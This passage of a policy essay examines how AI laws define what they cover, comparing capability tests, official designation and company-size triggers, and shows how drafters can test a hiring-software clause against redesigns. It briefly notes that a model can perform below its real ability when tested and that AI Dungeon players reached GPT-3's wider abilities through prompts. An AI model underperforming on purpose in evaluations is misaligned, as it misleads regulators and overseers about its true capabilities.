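The provider would struggle to tell whether it had to. The Act calls for "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including benchmarks, but names none. The Commission can add benchmarks, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have done so. Suppose a new model is the best in the world at writing software and two years behind its rivals in biology. The Act does not specify whether a model has to match the leaders in every ability, on average or in just one. Its definition of systemic risk mentions negative effects on public health, safety and security, which suggests that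 one dangerous ability should be enough, but a provider could reasonably conclude that it is not. Most providers below the compute threshold will probably assume that the category does not apply to them.

### Defining generality by tasks or scores

Lawmakers also have to define which models are general-purpose. Before the EU settled its definition, *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) compared several ways to measure generality. The Council's draft at the time covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition and translation. Uuk and colleagues thought this might even include linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight line to data. In a survey of EU start-ups, 45% said their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and 13% were not sure.

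The most concrete alternatives came from the policy researcher Nicolas Moës, who preferred to count a system as general-purpose if it scored above a fixed percentage on a standard EU test run by a European benchmarking institute. Until such a test existed, the definition would cover any system that could foreseeably do about ten or more tasks from an official list without substantial modification.

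The number of tasks a system performs depends on how finely the list divides them. One candidate list was O*NET, a US database of occupations with 19,500 task statements, in which recommending economic policies and advising on them are separate tasks. O*NET also groups work into about 300 broader activities, so a system could reach a ten-task threshold on the long list but not on the short one. Similarly, a program that transcribes speech in twelve languages could count as doing one task or twelve. Companies could also block tasks until their product did only nine, and Uuk and colleagues warn that developers might use any numerical threshold to avoid scrutiny.

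Counting the tasks a system can do also ignores quality. A basic autocomplete program can finish a complex report, but badly, so a second approach measures how well a system does each task. A third measures how easily it learns new tasks from a few examples. The third would help against a company that hides a general model behind a narrow product. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, customised the language model GPT-3 for role-playing, but players could reach GPT-3's other abilities by typing the right prompts. A fourth approach looks for abilities that emerge as models grow. It is much less useful to a regulator because users may discover an ability long after release, so a test that finds none proves little.

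The final Act requires a general-purpose model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks "competently", but it doesn't list the tasks or define competence. The Commission filled the gap with its guideline of 10^23 operations, which is much easier to apply than a test of capabilities but a much weaker indicator of what a model can do.

### What a test result depends on

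*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) sets out the many choices involved in a capability test. Testers choose the model version, the prompts, the tools available to the model, how much computation it may use on an answer, and whether to test the bare model or the finished assistant. The result describes the model only under those choices.

A model might solve 15% of a set of hacking problems when it has no tools and one attempt at each, but 60% when it can run code and try each one fifty times. If a law covers models that solve at least half the problems, whether it covers this model depends on the test set-up. A drafter therefore has to specify both the score and the set-up, including how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities. One reasonable standard would be the tools and budget available to a determined customer, although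 this would become more demanding as tools improved.

Developers usually want high scores, which help sell their models. When high scores on certain tests trigger legal duties, developers have a reason to want low scores on those tests, and a developer that runs its own tests can get them by putting little effort into drawing out the model's abilities. A model can also perform below its real ability when tested, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleaner in emissions tests than on the road.

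Chance also affects whether a rule covers a model that scores near the limit. Suppose a rule covers models that answer at least 80% of 200 questions correctly. A model that would get 82% right in the long run will score below 80% on about one test in five. If its developer can run the test five times, with fresh questions each time, and submit whichever result it likes, the model has about a two-in-three chance of avoiding the rule. With 2,000 questions, the chance of scoring below 80% on a single test drops below 1%, but writing that many good questions about a dangerous subject is expensive, and the developer must not see them in advance.

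Even a precise score may not measure the quality that testers care about, and Carro and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A model that does well on multiple-choice questions about viruses may be no help to somebody working in a laboratory, while one that does badly may still be good at finding mistakes in a procedure.

Outside testers would reduce the developer's influence, but the developer may still be able to choose a lenient one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework for legislation would address this "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and assigning them to companies. The framework would also bar evaluators from having financial ties to the developer. OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework is less specific. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a marked-up commentary on it by the Institute for Security and Technology,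 says that the proposal reads as a list of obligations, but that the most important ones, such as evaluations for severe risks, depend on steps OpenAI does not spell out.

### Designation by the Commission

The AI Act also lets the Commission designate individual models as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and tools, and the number of users.

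These criteria are broader than the capability test, because the Commission can designate a model for having an equivalent impact even if it is less capable than the leading models. Under the Annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The Commission could therefore designate an unremarkable model that many companies depend on. But companies can download an open model without registering, so even the most widely copied model in Europe might have no registered business users and fall outside the presumption.

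Providers above the compute threshold can argue that their model should not be classified as posing systemic risk, but the Act accepts this only "exceptionally" and because of the model's specific characteristics. The provider of an older model that newer ones have long overtaken, such as Llama 3.1 405B, might make this argument. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it needs new reasons.

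The Commission does not appear to have used its power to designate a model below the threshold, or to have announced that it accepted a provider's argument for an exception. The Act requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it did not appear to have done so by early December 2026. The absence of announcements is stronger evidence about designations than about exceptions, because providers make their arguments in confidential notifications. The Commission still has these powers. The Digital Omnibus did not change the systemic-risk rules, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*.

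The EU's Digital Markets Act also uses numerical thresholds that the Commission can depart from, in this case to identify "gatekeepers", the largest online platforms. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gatekeeper services although they met the thresholds. In April 2024, after an investigation of nearly eight months, it designated Apple's iPad operating system, which did not meet them.

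DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, seemed to be the kind of model that designation is meant to cover, because it was strong but trained with far less compute than the EU threshold. But the rules on general-purpose models applied only from August 2025, and by then newer models had overtaken R1. If the rules had already applied in January, an eight-month investigation like Apple's would have ended in September, when R1's weights were already on computers around the world.

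Designation is still hard to design around, because a company cannot know exactly which combination of features would trigger it. The same vagueness makes planning difficult for companies that are not trying to avoid the rules. Published criteria and a right to reassessment make the process fairer than an unannounced letter like the one the US government sent Anthropic in June 2026. The main weakness of designation is that someone at the Commission or on the scientific panel has to notice the model first.

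### The company as the unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as companies. Coverage would depend on a company's spending on AI research and development, not on its individual models. Regulators already supervise banks and insurers as companies. A bank supervisor, for example, examines how a bank manages risk without waiting for a particular loan to become dangerous.

Triggers based on the company address several problems that model triggers handle badly. A company's duties would be the same whether it distilled a model or trained it from scratch. The duties would also cover unreleased models, the security of the company's servers and staff use of AI in research. They would still apply if the company changed technique, since a developer that moves money from pre-training to heavier use of finished models is still spending it on AI.

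Spending is hard to define. Suppose a rule covers companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, and a laboratory buys chips for $3 billion. If it counts the whole price in the year of purchase, it is over the limit. If it spreads the cost over five years, the chips add $600 million a year, and it may be under. The rule's wording would also cover a carmaker that spends more than $1 billion a year on driver assistance research, although its software poses none of the risks that led to the rule. A drafter would have to exclude such companies without letting a general AI developer escape the rule by describing its work as something narrower.

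California's SB 53 combines a threshold for the model with one for the company. A "large frontier developer" must have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these developers have the law's heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

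The affiliate clause prevents the simplest way of avoiding the rule, moving a model into a small subsidiary. It covers any company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. It does not clearly cover a laboratory in which a large company holds a 40% stake, pays for the computing and has the exclusive right to sell the model. Whether that amounts to control would depend on the contracts.

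In a similar arrangement in 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an AI start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company. The UK's competition authority decided that the deal counted as a merger, then cleared it. An AI regulator could also examine the substance of an arrangement if the law let it look beyond formal ownership.

Revenue also lags behind capability. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within about a year without releasing a product. A company like that could use far more than 10^26 operations to train a model without becoming a large developer under California's law. A company whose sales jumped from $50 million in 2026 to $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. A spending condition would cover both companies sooner, because developers pay for training before they earn anything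 from it.

Size conditions miss small specialist firms. A firm of ten researchers who adapt a published model to design toxins would have little revenue, modest spending and a small compute bill. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by a Washington think tank, notes that California and New York put duties only on developers, while the vetoed SB 1047 would also have covered compute providers and auditors. Duties on cloud companies would give regulators another way to learn about small developers, but only those that rent a great deal of computing power.

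### The scope of Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed US legislation that draws on several of these triggers. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory testing modelled on aviation, and Anthropic published a framework alongside it in June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports that the framework covered models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer also earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending condition would cover a heavily funded laboratory with no sales. But revenue "from AI" is easier to dispute than the total revenue that California uses, since a search company could argue about how much of its advertising income depends on AI.

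In October a draft bill written by Anthropic circulated in Congress. *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that the bill's threshold of 10^25 operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer mark the frontier, but if the bill kept the June conditions on company size, a start-up would stay outside it until it had grown large. According to Lawfare, a legal affairs site, Amodei has repeatedly called for fewer hurdles for young companies not working at the frontier. AI safety advocates attacked the bill because they said it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

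In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation on 30 November based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Some of these would apply to models and others to companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that companies would assess each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and that government agencies or testers licensed by those agencies would examine it. Every frontier company would have to admit outside evaluators with "roughly employee-like access".

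According to Michael Parekh's newsletter post *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the outline applies only to companies at or near the frontier. Neither Parekh nor Stanton reports a figure for compute, revenue or spending. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would be covered on any reading. Whether a company six months behind them is covered depends on what "near" means. A separate problem is who could enforce the duties against a foreign developer that publishes its weights. The June figures are the best available guide to the intended scope, but Amodei may have changed them after the October criticism.

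The speed limit also needs a capability test. Amodei suggests a waiting period before a model with "significantly greater capabilities" can help improve later models, and Parekh gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days. A developer could try to avoid the wait by training a series of models, each only slightly better than the one before. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that completed the wait, but they would still have to define "significantly" and choose the tests.

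### Accuracy, cost, certainty and avoidance

| Trigger | Accuracy | Cost | Legal certainty | Ease of avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | High for abilities that testers look for and can draw out | High for every model, and tests need replacing | Low unless the rule fixes the tests and the set-up | Easy if the developer runs the test, harder if the regulator assigns the tester |
| Official designation | Good for models the regulator knows about | High for each decision, but decisions are few | Low before a decision, high after it | Hard to plan for, though a model can spread before the decision |
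| Company size | Good for leading developers, poor for small specialists | Low, because companies already keep accounts | High once the rule defines revenue or spending | Hard for a group that controls its laboratories, easy for an independent firm |

Company size is probably the best basis for deciding which developers to supervise, because it is easy to apply and the largest developers are the most likely to reach a new dangerous ability first. Capability tests are better than size for deciding what those developers must do, since a large company may have one model that can plan cyberattacks and twenty that cannot, and the heaviest precautions should apply only to the dangerous one. The tests also become more reliable inside a supervised company, where evaluators can see how staff obtained the results and repeat the tests. Lawmakers could then reserve official designation for a company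 below the size limit whose model turns out to be unusually capable.

Even that combination would miss the ten researchers with the toxin model under current EU rules. Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a kind of input and output, but the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and theirs does one task well. A separate, low compute threshold for biological models, like the one in the revoked 2023 US executive order, would cover many harmless models too. If it required only notification, each developer would have little extra work, and the regulator would learn which models it should test.

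## Testing a draft definition against redesign

Lawmakers could have found several of the gaps described so far before companies used them. For example, the 2022 US chip limits covered only chips that met two conditions. If lawmakers had considered chips that met one condition but not the other, they would have anticipated Nvidia's A800.

Yew and colleagues take their method from computer security, where a "red team" attacks a system to find its flaws before criminals do. They cite the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who compares legal loopholes to flaws in computer code and tax advisers to the hackers who look for them. They applied the method to the AI Act after it had passed. The method is more useful on a draft, because legislators can change the wording more easily.

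### A procedure for drafters

A drafter can test a definition in five steps:

1. State the harm the rule should prevent, in terms of what happens to people.
2. List the cheapest redesigns that leave the harm unchanged.
3. Run the draft on each redesign.
4. Repair the wording wherever it misses one.
5. Count the harmless products that the repaired wording now covers, and narrow it if there are too many.

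The drafter should go through both lists again after each revision, because new wording can reopen an old gap or cover a product that an earlier version left out.

A redesign belongs on the list if it costs the company less than compliance would and leaves the harm in place. A change that takes a programmer a week usually costs less than compliance. Choosing interviewees by lottery does not belong on the list, because the employer has stopped relying on software to judge them and a law against bad software judgements does not need to cover that.

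Engineers and lawyers at the companies concerned are best placed to write the list, but they have little reason to reveal their best ideas. A government could pay outsiders for each gap they find, as software companies do for security flaws.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, expects companies to split up or rebrand high-risk systems to avoid thresholds, and recommends simulating their reactions before a rule takes effect. A simulation could help estimate how many companies would choose each redesign, but it would need cost figures that companies keep private. To test a single clause, a written list of possible redesigns is enough to start with.

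### One clause and five redesigns

Suppose a draft law on hiring software covers "an AI system that scores job applicants". The harm is that an applicant loses a fair chance at a job because the software misjudged them and nobody noticed. Five easy redesigns could take a system outside this definition without removing that harm.

| Redesign | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Bands | The software hides the score and labels each applicant "high fit" or "low fit" | Recruiters interview the people it prefers |
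| Human review | A recruiter approves each result | Busy recruiters mostly follow the software |
| General assistant | A recruiter pastes CVs into a chatbot and asks for a ranking | The ranking produces the shortlist |
| Two vendors | One vendor's AI extracts facts from CVs, and another vendor's dashboard sorts applicants by them | The combination produces the shortlist |
| Advice | The software suggests what recruiters should ask particular applicants | Recruiters avoid people about whom it raises doubts |

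The test also needs a list of harmless products. The first nine below come from the European Commission's draft guidelines, which either exempt them or leave them out of the high-risk category:

- an interview scheduler
- a program that checks professional licences against an official register
- a database that organises CVs so that recruiters can search them
- a program that sends applicants a personalised acknowledgement
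- a checker for discriminatory wording in job advertisements
- an audit tool that looks for bias in anonymised past decisions
- an assistant that answers new employees' questions
- a program that helps applicants tailor their CVs
- a program that ranks vacancies for job-seekers
- a general chatbot that office staff use for letters and translations

The draft probably misses a redesign that sorts applicants into labelled bands, because a label is not obviously a score. Adding "or labels" would cover it, but the clause would then also cover the licence checker, which labels each applicant "confirmed" or "not confirmed". The clause would still miss software that writes more favourable paragraphs about some applicants than others. Describing what the software does works better than listing formats. The Commission's hiring examples treat scores, "top 5" lists and fit categories alike.

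The clause could therefore cover any AI system that "evaluates" applicants. That wording takes in two harmless products, the CV helper and the vacancy ranker, because both compare a person with a job. The Commission leaves them out partly because they share their recommendations only with the candidate, and the clause can use the same condition:

> An AI system that evaluates job applicants, whatever form the result takes, unless only the applicant receives it.

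The word "only" prevents a vendor from asking applicants to run the software themselves and attach the result to their application.

**Human review.** The original draft already covers this redesign, since a system scores applicants even if a recruiter has the last word. But a vendor could still dispute whether it sells an "AI system" at all. The AI Act's definition requires some autonomy, and Yew and colleagues expect companies to argue that software has none if it only gives advice that people can ignore. They point to a similar argument about US medical device rules, which companies can reportedly sometimes avoid by having a professional review the software's output. They also note that people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the review may protect nobody. The drafter can settle the point in the text:

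> An AI system that evaluates job applicants, whatever form the result takes and whether or not a person reviews it, unless only the applicant receives it.

The new wording covers none of the ten harmless products, but it has a drawback. An employer whose recruiters rate every applicant first, and open the software's results afterwards to look for good people they had overlooked, would have the same duties as one that follows the software blindly. An exemption for such employers would be fair, but many others would claim it, and New York's Local Law 144 shows that a regulator learns little when employers decide for themselves whether a law applies.

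**General assistant.** Whether the clause covers a chatbot depends on what "evaluates" means. If it means "can evaluate", the clause covers every capable chatbot, including the one that office staff use for letters. It might also cover the onboarding assistant and the acknowledgement program, if they run on a model that would rank CVs on request. If it means "is sold for evaluating", the recruiter's chatbot escapes. The drafter can avoid the choice by giving duties to companies for what they sell and what they do:

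> A company has duties under this law if it sells AI made for evaluating job applicants or uses any AI to evaluate them. The form of the result and any human review make no difference. The duties do not apply if only the applicant receives the result.

This wording doesn't cover any harmless products, but it would impose legal duties on some harmless users, such as a café owner who pastes three CVs into a chatbot. The duties would have to be ones an employer can carry out without access to the model, such as telling applicants that AI was used, keeping the prompts, and checking whether the ranking changes when only the name on a CV is changed. An exemption for employers with fewer than 50 applicants a year would spare the café owner, but it would also give larger employers a reason to keep their applicant count below 50.

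The employer could buy a CV-reading AI from one vendor and an ordinary scoring formula from another. It could then argue that it uses AI only to read CVs and that the formula does the evaluating, while neither vendor sells AI made for evaluating people. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the combination would be assessed as a whole, but the guidelines do not specify which company is responsible for it.

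The drafter could cover any company that knows, or should know, that employers use its AI to evaluate applicants. That would bring in the licence checker, the CV database and, once again, the general chatbot, whose maker can hardly be unaware that recruiters use it this way. Limiting the duty to products made for hiring removes the chatbot:

> A company has duties under this law if it uses AI, alone or with other software, to evaluate job applicants. A company also has duties if it sells AI made for hiring and knows, or should know, that employers use it to evaluate applicants. The duties apply regardless of the form of the result or any human review. They do not apply if only the applicant receives the result.

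The licence checker and the CV database are still covered. The drafter could exempt software that reports only facts, but that would also exempt the vendor that extracts facts for the sorting dashboard. It seems better to keep both products covered and require little of their makers, perhaps only that they publish error rates. Error rates matter because the checker is not entirely harmless: a nurse can lose a job if it wrongly reports her as unlicensed.

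**Advice.** A vendor could now sell software that "coaches recruiters" and, it says, evaluates no one. For 40 of 200 applicants it suggests a question, such as why they left their last job after four months. For the other 160 it suggests nothing, and recruiters soon learn whom to prefer. The drafter can borrow the Commission's distinction between general information and advice on a particular case, but advice on particular applicants would include the interview scheduler's suggestion that somebody needs a longer slot or a sign-language interpreter. The clause therefore needs one more exception:

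> A company has duties under this law if it uses AI, alone or with other software, to evaluate job applicants or to get advice on particular applicants. A company also has duties if it sells AI made for hiring and knows, or should know, that employers use it for either purpose. The duties apply regardless of the form of the output or any human review. They do not apply to practical arrangements for interviews, or if only the applicant receives the output.

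A scheduler that gave weaker applicants the last slots would not qualify for the exception, because it would be evaluating applicants through its timetable.

The clause has grown from 7 words to 76. It covers all five redesigns, but also two of the ten harmless products, though a different list of products would give a different count. It still does not cover a points formula derived from a model that the vendor has deleted, because no AI is left when the employer uses the formula. Removing "AI" from the clause would close that gap, but the clause would then also cover a spreadsheet that sorts applicants by experience. Yew and colleagues mention a proposal to rename the AI Act the "Algorithms Act" or "Software Act" and cover such programs openly, but doubt the public would support it. A drafter may reasonably leave the gap open, as long as legislators know it exists.

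### Rules against splitting

Drafters cannot list redesigns that nobody has thought of yet, so some laws include an anti-avoidance clause, which requires the authority to disregard a restructuring made to escape the rule.

The EU's Digital Markets Act has an anti-circumvention rule for its numerical thresholds, which include 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 13 (official text on EUR-Lex), a company may not "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services by contractual, technical or any other means to get under the thresholds. If a company split a messaging app with 60 million EU users into two apps with 30 million each, running on the same servers, the European Commission could demand information about the change and still designate the company as a gatekeeper.

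The company would risk little by attempting the split. The Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover for breaking a gatekeeper's main obligations, but its list of offences does not include splitting. The company could be fined up to 1% of turnover if it failed to notify the Commission that it met the thresholds, or gave misleading information. Article 13 therefore works mainly by making the split ineffective.

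A similar clause would suit AI rules based on compute or revenue, because it would let a regulator treat a laboratory and its main funder as one company if they had stayed formally separate to keep under a limit. It would help less with the hiring clause, because two independent vendors have not split anything.

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a transaction to avoid the report is a crime. The statute, published on govinfo as *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited*, applies to anyone who arranges transactions "for the purpose of evading" the reports. The penalty is up to five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases. The purpose matters because the deposits may look the same. A drug dealer might deposit $9,000 at a time to avoid a report, while a shopkeeper might do so because her insurance covers no more than that in cash.

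Investigators did not always look for the purpose behind split deposits. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit of the US tax authority by its inspector general, TIGTA, examined cases in which the authority had seized money over suspected deposit splitting. In 91% of the 278 investigations where the auditors could trace the money, it came from legal sources. The owners included jewellers, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents generally relied on the pattern of deposits instead of asking the owners about it first. In 54 cases the owners gave reasonable explanations, and in most of these the auditors found no sign that anyone had checked them. TIGTA reported that the government kept $17.1 million.

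Splitting deposits to avoid a report is a crime even if the money comes from a legal source, so the 91% is not an error rate. But according to the authority's procedures, the seizures were meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and most of the people affected did not appear to belong to one. One reason was that the Department of Justice had encouraged "quick hits", which took less time than drug or money laundering cases. In October 2014 the authority decided to pursue only money from illegal sources unless there were exceptional circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 owners to ask for their money back.

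An offence of training a model just below a compute threshold could go wrong in the same way. Investigators could most easily start with developers that publish their compute figures, and a developer that reports 9.5 × 10^24 operations may not have needed more. The Digital Markets Act's approach is safer for AI, because a company that split its product for innocent reasons loses only the advantage of the split.

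### Judging a service by what it does

Courts can also close a gap by asking what a service does and ignoring how its maker built it. Aereo, a US company, let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet for a monthly fee, without a licence from the programmes' owners. US copyright law lets only the owner perform a work "publicly".

The Supreme Court's opinion, reproduced by the World Intellectual Property Organization, describes how Aereo kept thousands of dime-sized antennas in a warehouse. When a subscriber chose a programme, Aereo assigned her an antenna of her own, saved a personal copy and streamed it to her a few seconds later. If 10,000 people watched the same match, the system used 10,000 antennas and made 10,000 copies. One large antenna could have served them all, but separate antennas let Aereo argue that each stream was a private transmission. Two lower courts refused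 the broadcasters an injunction.

The Supreme Court ruled against Aereo by six votes to three on 25 June 2014, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion relied on the history of copyright law, which Congress had amended in 1976 to cover cable television companies. Aereo did much the same thing for its customers as those companies did, and subscribers and broadcasters could not see the technical differences. Breyer reasoned that if those differences mattered, cable companies could escape copyright by changing their equipment. The Court said that its ruling was limited and did not decide how the law applied to online storage or remote video recorders.

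Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, wanted to keep the test lower courts used, which asks who chooses the material. A copy shop is not directly liable for what its customers copy, and Scalia thought Aereo's subscribers chose the material in the same way. He objected that the majority had replaced this test with a "looks-like-cable-TV" standard and given no criteria for applying it.

Scalia then tested possible criteria much as a drafter would. If the rule covered only live television, Aereo could make viewers wait until a programme had finished and otherwise carry on as before. If it covered any service that records broadcasts at a user's request, it would include the remote video recorders that the majority had declined to rule on. He expected courts to need years, perhaps decades, to decide which existing systems the ruling covered, while the designers of future ones would have to "take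 their chances". He agreed that Aereo's service should not be allowed, but thought that closing loopholes was a job for Congress.

The majority was probably right about Aereo, since one antenna could have done everything for viewers that its thousands of antennas did. But the dissent identified a real problem. Aereo had won in two courts before it lost, and it filed for bankruptcy that November. A company that relied on those earlier rulings could not have known which similarity would count against it.

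The Court could compare Aereo with an industry that Congress had clearly meant to cover. A judge applying an AI law may have no such comparison unless the law states which harm it is meant to prevent. The first step of the drafting procedure therefore also helps courts. If the hiring law states that it protects applicants from software that misjudges them, a court can ask whether a new product exposes them to that risk.

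### The cost in legal certainty

Longer definitions also make it harder for honest designers to know whether a rule covers their product. Suppose a start-up sells software that transcribes job interviews and highlights the passage in which an applicant answers each question. The original 7-word clause clearly does not cover it, because the software scores nobody. Under the 76-word clause, coverage depends on whether highlighting a passage counts as evaluating the speaker. The start-up can pay for compliance it may not need, drop the highlights, or launch without complying and risk breaking the rule. A large vendor has the same problem but can afford better legal advice.

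Legislators can reduce this cost by publishing examples of systems the definition covers and systems it doesn't, as the Commission's draft does for hiring. They can let a company ask the regulator for a binding answer before it launches a product, though the regulator then needs enough staff to reply quickly. They can also require a company that guessed wrong in good faith to comply from then on, without fining it.

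The AI Act partly takes this last approach. According to the European Commission's draft, Article 80 lets a national authority examine a system that its provider classified as not high-risk and order the provider to bring it into compliance. If the authority finds that the provider misclassified the system to get around the requirements, it can also impose a penalty under Article 99. The authority therefore has to prove motive to impose that penalty, but not to order compliance.

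The Commission presents Article 80 as a safeguard against misuse of the exemptions in Article 6(3). It is less clear how much the article helps against a provider that removes every mention of hiring from its materials and so claims no exemption. The article will also have little effect until the duties for the listed uses start in December 2027.

### Staff to apply flexible rules

An authority can apply a numerical limit by reading a figure, but to apply a clause about purpose or function it has to examine the product, ask for records and argue with the company's lawyers. Each repair to the hiring clause therefore moves work from the drafters to the investigators.

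The Commission's unit for evaluating general-purpose models had 36 people when Stan reported on it in July 2026, or roughly one for each provider that the Commission asked for information in August. It does not supervise hiring software, which is mostly the responsibility of national authorities.

A regulator with so few staff will examine only a small share of the products that a flexible clause might cover. It can still deter avoidance if it examines the largest vendors and publishes its reasoning, because smaller companies can then see how it interprets the clause. If it waits for complaints, it will miss most hiring cases, since applicants rarely know that software rejected them. When the enforcement budget is small, drafters should probably accept a few more gaps in exchange for a clause that companies can apply to themselves.

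### Revising thresholds on a schedule

Numerical thresholds need revising even if nobody designs around them. The US government revised its chip limits only after Nvidia had been selling chips just outside them for about a year. A law can set the dates for such revisions in advance.

The AI Act does this only in part. The Commission can change the list of high-risk uses by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, under the conditions in Article 7. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether the list needs changing. The Commission must amend the compute threshold when necessary, but the Act appears to set no date for checking whether it needs amending.

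Legislators should usually schedule a review of a compute threshold rather than set its future value in advance. Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold and larger training runs are a reason to raise it, and nobody can settle in advance which will matter more. If methods become three times as efficient every year, for example, a developer needs only about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to match what took 10^25 two years earlier.

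A review deadline may not be enough, because regulators miss deadlines, as the Commission did with its high-risk guidelines. A law could also specify what happens if a review is late, for example that the threshold lapses or that a temporary one replaces it. Companies often benefit from an outdated threshold, and this rule would give them a reason to press for a decision.

Fixed dates also let companies time their launches. If a revised threshold exempted models already on sale, as the AI Act's high-risk rules do for most older systems, developers near the threshold would hurry to release models before the change. Legislators could avoid this by applying the new threshold to all models still on sale a year later.

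Each review should also repeat the five steps with redesigns that companies have used. In the EU, the register of exempt systems will help identify these redesigns. If 60 vendors of hiring software register in one year and 50 of them claim their product performs only a "narrow procedural task", the Commission will know which exemption to examine first.
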